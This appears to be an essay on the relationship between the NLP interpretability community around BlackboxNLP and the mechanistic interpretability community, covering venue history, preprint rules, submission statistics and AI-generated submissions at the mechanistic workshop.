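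*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes the related point that deep learning researchers have reason to consider usefulness when choosing a project. Most hope their results will eventually be useful, and although they cannot predict this reliably, their guesses are better than chance.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is necessary, and their own examples support this. Geva and colleagues' lookup-table idea didn't point to any particular action when it appeared, so a test of immediate usefulness would have counted against it. The founders of BlackboxNLP came from cognitive science and considered learning how a network handles "The keys to the cabinet" a result in itself. Usefulness is a fairer test for researchers who justify their work by promising safer or better models.

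## How far the venues bring the two communities together

### From images to language

The researchers who brought circuits and sparse autoencoders to language models first studied image models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the original Circuits thread, which researchers at OpenAI published between March 2020 and April 2021. They tried to explain image classifiers from their neurons and the weights connecting them. In computer vision at the time, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision, and many researchers had begun to distrust these maps. Olah wanted a name that distinguished the new work from saliency maps.

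The approach was new in computer vision, but NLP researchers had been examining neurons, attention heads and activations for several years. Few people in machine learning followed their work. Saphra had found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference.

Several members of the Circuits group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe see the work that followed as a direct continuation of NLP interpretability by people who had not engaged with it. Many of the newcomers' methods have close relatives in older NLP research:

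| Mechanistic interpretability community | Earlier work in NLP |
|---|---|
| Steering vectors | Adding and subtracting word vectors (2013) |
| Attention heads with one clear function, such as induction heads (2022) | Heads with predictable patterns in BERT (2019) |
| Sparse autoencoders (2023) | Sparse encodings of words (2018) |
| Activation patching, which a popular guide credited to a 2022 paper | Activation patching in two papers from 2020 |

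Geiger, Richardson and Potts presented one of the two patching papers from 2020, a study of negation in BERT, at BlackboxNLP. But the newcomers also produced new results, in addition to rediscovering old ones. Their work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together, whereas earlier researchers had described single heads, and it excited people in NLP.

### The quarrel of 2023

At first, the two communities knew little of each other's work. The reading lists in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability started with papers from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could finish one without reading any of the earlier research on LSTMs or BERT. Many NLP researchers did not know that a second community was growing on forums they never read.

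When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences in 2023, NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, the BlackboxNLP organiser, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on controlling models through their activations, but objected that it left out about five years of work on the same topics, including better baselines. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

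In a 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda, a researcher in the field who is now at Google DeepMind, wrote that it "feels distinct" and attributed this to its culture, research taste and standards of evidence. Nanda did not give a strict technical definition, and Saphra and Wiegreffe show how hard it would have been to write one. Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but placed the 2022 paper he credited with the technique outside the field.

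Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the NLP side and presented their history at BlackboxNLP, to an audience likely to sympathise. But they discussed it with Olah and Nanda, and they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. A more serious limitation is that they assign a paper to a community by how its lead authors entered the field, whatever the paper contains. This fits their argument that the split is cultural, but it also means that no change in methods could count as the two groups coming together.

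Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give a more positive account, in which the clash led to a "productive dialogue" and each side began to adopt the other's methods. They rely heavily on Saphra and Wiegreffe for the history, so their account is not independent evidence. They also describe AI safety as the shared goal of both communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead list social responsibility, curiosity and the wish for better tools as shared motives, and associate the concern about catastrophic risk with the mechanistic side.

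The word "mechanistic" soon stopped being a reliable sign of which community a researcher belonged to. Charities concerned with AI risk had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and many students wanted to work on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe openly acknowledge that NLP researchers had good reasons to adopt the label for work they were already doing. BlackboxNLP's organisers added the term to their call for papers in 2023, but because of this relabelling, the addition is little evidence of whether new people came.

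### What kept newcomers away from ACL venues

Until the middle of 2023, the mechanistic interpretability community shared most of its research on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Researchers can post their work online the day they finish it, and readers can dispute it the same day. Some members of the community opposed formal publication because they feared that a better understanding of language models would help companies build dangerous ones sooner.

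This habit made the work hard for outsiders to find. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for works that mention both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning", and found 23 from 2024. That year, the first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML alone received 143 submissions.

When these researchers did submit work for peer review, they mostly chose general machine learning conferences. Many had come from computer vision, other areas of machine learning or outside the field. A language conference is not an obvious venue for someone who wants to explain neural networks of any kind.

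ACL's old preprint policy gave them another reason to stay away. Authors could not post a preprint with their names on it from one month before the submission deadline until they had a decision. They could post one earlier, but were not supposed to update or promote it during review. The policy was meant to stop reviewers from finding out who had written a paper.

Under the ACL 2026 timetable, for example, the ban would have run from 5 December to 4 April. A group that finished a study just before Christmas would have had to keep it offline for more than three months or skip ACL that year. Researchers used to posting their results immediately had little reason to accept this, especially as the large machine learning conferences let authors post preprints during review.

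ACL dropped the restriction in 2024. Authors may now post and discuss a preprint under their own names at any time, although the version they submit must still be anonymous. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the old policy helped discourage the mechanistic community, and they welcomed the change.

The policy was probably not the main obstacle. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg presented their study of Othello at BlackboxNLP in 2023, before the change. If the ban had kept many others away, their numbers should have risen after 2024 and stayed higher, but they did not.

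### The 2023 call and the panel

In a public post in 2023, Belinkov invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to ACL venues, noting that all the main NLP conferences had an interpretability track. Belinkov asked them to submit even if they disagreed with other approaches to interpretability, because "engagement through common conferences would help the community grow". Belinkov also described BlackboxNLP as the largest workshop in NLP for several years. Belinkov was well placed to know this but was also advertising the workshop, and gave no figures.

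The organisers of BlackboxNLP followed this up in Singapore that December by inviting mechanistic interpretability researchers to join a panel on their field. One of the speakers was Nanda, who also had a paper at the workshop that day. The panel discussed the divide openly, and Nanda conceded that mechanistic interpretability researchers' new interest in peer review had not extended to the specialised NLP venues, even though these had similar aims and methods.

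In the post, Belinkov told newcomers that the venues existed and that their work was welcome there. The panel gave people from both groups a reason to be in the same room, as Catherine Olsson's keynote had the year before. Neither the post nor the panel changed what a researcher gained by publishing at BlackboxNLP rather than at a machine learning conference.

### Who publishes at BlackboxNLP

Saphra and Wiegreffe repeated Nanda's point in 2024, writing that the effort to engage with peer review had not extended to NLP's own interpretability venues. Their paper appeared in that year's BlackboxNLP proceedings, which are also the best evidence against their claim. Nanda and Arthur Conmy co-wrote *Gemma Scope*, the paper in that volume on Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders. Four papers on interventions also have Nanda, Conmy or Can Rager as a co-author, which makes at least five of the 35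 archival papers.

*Gemma Scope* is an especially informative case because Google DeepMind was releasing the autoencoders for anyone to download and did not need a workshop to publicise them. Its researchers presumably wanted a peer-reviewed paper or more users in NLP. But the jump in 2024 may partly reflect a backlog, since some of the five papers were not new. The study of sentiment, for instance, had circulated as a preprint since 2023.

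In 2025, however, none of those three people wrote any of BlackboxNLP's 32 archival papers, according to the contents page of the proceedings. The clearest contribution from the mechanistic side was *Circuit-Tracer*, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote with Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic. The organisers gave it one of only three talks.

Three names are a small sample. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has a longer author list, which is a convenient sample of the people who work in the field. Sixteen of its first 21 authors gave a company or an independent research organisation as their affiliation, whereas all eight of BlackboxNLP's 2026 organisers had university posts. The table shows how many of those 21 people took part in the workshop.

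| Role at BlackboxNLP | Number of the 21 | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Author of an archival paper, 2023 to 2025 | at least 5 | Nanda, Wattenberg, Conmy, Lindsey, Casper |
| Author of an archival paper, 2025 | 2 | Lindsey, Casper |
| Reviewer, 2025 | 0 | |
| Invited speaker, 2025 | 0 | |
| Organiser, 2025 or 2026 | 0 | |

Some of the field's leading figures have published at BlackboxNLP, but they have not helped to run it. The reviewers matter most here, because they decide what counts as new and which comparisons an author should have made. On this evidence, the NLP interpretability community still makes those decisions.

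The sample leans towards senior people, who may have little time to review for a workshop, and it misses those who move between the two groups. Hanna reviewed for the 2025 workshop, helped build the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and wrote *Circuit-Tracer* with people at Anthropic. Aryaman Arora, who introduced CausalGym and later studied circuits made of neurons, was also a reviewer. It is hard to say which community either belongs to, and they probably do more to connect the two than a panel could.

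Research topics from the mechanistic side have spread further at these venues than its researchers have. Of the 26 extended abstracts at the 2025 workshop, three were about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one was about linguistic signs of misalignment. Both are typical concerns of AI safety. Another abstract was about transcoders, the networks that *Circuit-Tracer* uses. The proceedings list the abstracts without their authors' names, so a few more people from the mechanistic side may have taken part than the archival papers suggest.

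Fewer mechanistic interpretability researchers came to BlackboxNLP in 2025. Its move from Miami to Suzhou may have discouraged those based in the United States and Britain. Researchers also had an alternative in the mechanistic interpretability workshop, which was held that December at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, only a month after the Suzhou meeting. In 2024 the workshop had been in July, months before BlackboxNLP.

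### The rival workshops

The mechanistic interpretability workshop has now run three times. Its programme chairs for 2026, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, give the number of submissions to each edition:

| Edition | Submissions | Growth since the previous edition |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 143 | |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | 124% |
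| ICML 2026 | 801 | 150% |

BlackboxNLP received 99 submissions in 2025, less than a third as many as the NeurIPS workshop a month later. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say the NeurIPS workshop attracted over 600 attendees in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the 2026 edition. A similar number of people signed up for the first BlackboxNLP in 2018, so the older workshop once drew comparable interest.

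The 2026 workshop received 801 submissions and had room for about 200 posters in the hall. It accepted more papers than that, because the chairs did not want to reject good papers for lack of space and took further ones as virtual posters. People sometimes mistake the number of places in the hall for the number of accepted papers. Using it in a comparison with BlackboxNLP's 58% acceptance rate would make the newer workshop look more selective than it was.

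The 801 submissions also overstate how much the community has grown. The chairs noticed that many abstracts made no sense to them even after several readings, and ran every submission through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. They rejected 59 papers without review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the references were badly fabricated. Papers with a single author rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, which is roughly

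0.24 × 801 − 0.09 × 143 ≈ 192 − 13 = 179

extra papers, or just over a quarter of the total increase. These papers were more likely than average to read as AI-generated, as were those by people who submitted several papers as first author.

The workshop's spotlight papers were still mostly written by people, and in over 90% of them the detector, Pangram, flagged less than a quarter of the text as AI-generated. Reviewing was affected more. Half of all reviews in 2026 contained at least one flagged passage, and 17% were flagged throughout. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had both a human review and an AI-generated one, and the AI-generated reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. Pangram's result depends only on the style of the writing, so a flagged paper may still report real experiments. Even so, a workshop of this size has trouble finding a competent reviewer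 for every paper.

### Where the two groups already meet

NLP researchers have been more willing to go to machine learning venues than machine learning researchers have been to go to NLP venues. Besides Nanda, the organisers of the 2024 workshop at ICML included Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, who had both published important early work at ACL venues. Andrew Lee, a chair of the 2026 edition, had presented the Othello study at BlackboxNLP with Nanda. Another chair, Iván Arcuschin, helped create the benchmark behind BlackboxNLP's shared task.

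The ICML 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability was even more mixed. Five of the eight organisers of BlackboxNLP 2026 had posters there, according to ICML's programme. Four of them co-wrote the benchmark, as did Sarah Wiegreffe. The fifth, Hosein Mohebbi, had a poster on speech models with two of BlackboxNLP's founders, Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała. Mohebbi's poster was in the same session as three that Nanda co-wrote. Naomi Saphra and Samuel Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, were both on the closing panel.

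The two communities meet, and in 2025 they met more fully at ICML than at BlackboxNLP. Where they meet hardly matters for the goal Saphra and Wiegreffe had in mind, but it matters more for the ACL venues, whose best researchers may go elsewhere without many others coming in return.

### The case for sharing the ACL venues

The strength of the ACL venues is their reviewers' knowledge of the earlier literature. A BlackboxNLP reviewer in 2022 could have told an author that activation patching was at least two years old, because the workshop had published one of the first papers to use it. Such corrections save researchers from repeating experiments and mistakes.

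Unlike the mechanistic workshops, BlackboxNLP also publishes proceedings. A paper that appears only at a mechanistic workshop therefore has no permanent place in the literature. Careful reviewing may also be easier at a smaller workshop, though ACL venues receive AI-generated papers too, and ACL already rejects submissions with invented references.

The ACL venues, however, are about language. A researcher who finds the same kind of circuit in an image model and a language model can present only the language-model finding at BlackboxNLP without going beyond the workshop's scope. On BlackboxNLP's 2026 website, the organisers do not name AI safety, which drew many of the newcomers to the subject, among the fields that inspire the workshop. The main conferences' track has no keyword for circuits or mechanistic interpretability. Adding one would be an easy way to show newcomers that the track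 is for them and to find them suitable reviewers.

### The case for staying with machine learning venues

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno argue that mechanistic interpretability belongs at ICML because anyone who has trained a neural network has probably wondered how it works. The field's findings can matter to several of the conference's other subjects, and the people who design and train new models attend and can hear about them.

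The workshops have also adapted to the way the community works. The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) invited position pieces and clear explanations of poorly explained concepts, and cited as a model a 2021 report that Anthropic had published online. In its call for submissions, the NeurIPS Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) promised an "expansive view" of what advances the field. BlackboxNLP also accepts opinion pieces and software, but its archival papers follow the usual conference format.

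The community now also holds its main arguments at these workshops. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 programme around the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, which had begun with posts by Nanda's team and its critics. Someone who attended only BlackboxNLP would have missed it.

The workshop has no guaranteed place, which weakens this position. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals (22%), and ICML (2026) decides case by case whether to let the same organisers run a workshop again or give another group a turn. BlackboxNLP has to apply each year too, but it has won a place at an ACL conference nine times in a row. Machine learning reviewers are also less likely to know the older NLP work, and unfamiliarity with that work started the quarrel.

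### The case for a separate conference

Arditi and colleagues calculate that two more doublings would bring their workshop to about 3,200 submissions, roughly as many as ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received in 2022. They say the workshop would then be the size of a small conference, but they do not propose founding one.

A conference with its own proceedings has some appeal because it would not have to reapply for a slot every year or limit itself to 200 posters. It could cover language, images and anything else that neural networks process, and it would belong to neither community. If its founders came from both communities, they could appoint reviewers from both, which neither BlackboxNLP nor the mechanistic workshops have fully managed.

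A new conference would also need several thousand competent reviews a year from a field that struggled to review 742 papers in 2026. The chairs suggest publishing the authors' names for every submission, including rejected ones, to discourage people from submitting work they have not checked. One reader of their analysis wondered instead about separate venues for AI safety research done with heavy help from AI. Until some such measure works, recent submission figures are a poor guide to how many serious papers a new conference would attract.

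A separate conference could also isolate interpretability from the rest of NLP. Most of the ACL and EMNLP papers that cite papers in the interpretability track come from other tracks. Researchers in translation or dialogue probably come across the track's papers partly because they attend the same conference, and few of them would travel to a separate one on interpretability.

The existing rules already let authors use both kinds of venue. The mechanistic workshops are non-archival, and the 2026 edition welcomed work at any stage, including papers already accepted by ICML (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). A paper on reasoning chains by Weiqiu You and colleagues appeared at ICML's actionable interpretability workshop in July 2025 and as an abstract at BlackboxNLP that November. The dates fitted even better in 2026, when the organisers planned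 the mechanistic workshop in Seoul for 10 or 11 July and BlackboxNLP's deadline was 17 July. That left authors about a week to revise a paper in light of what they had heard and submit it for the proceedings.
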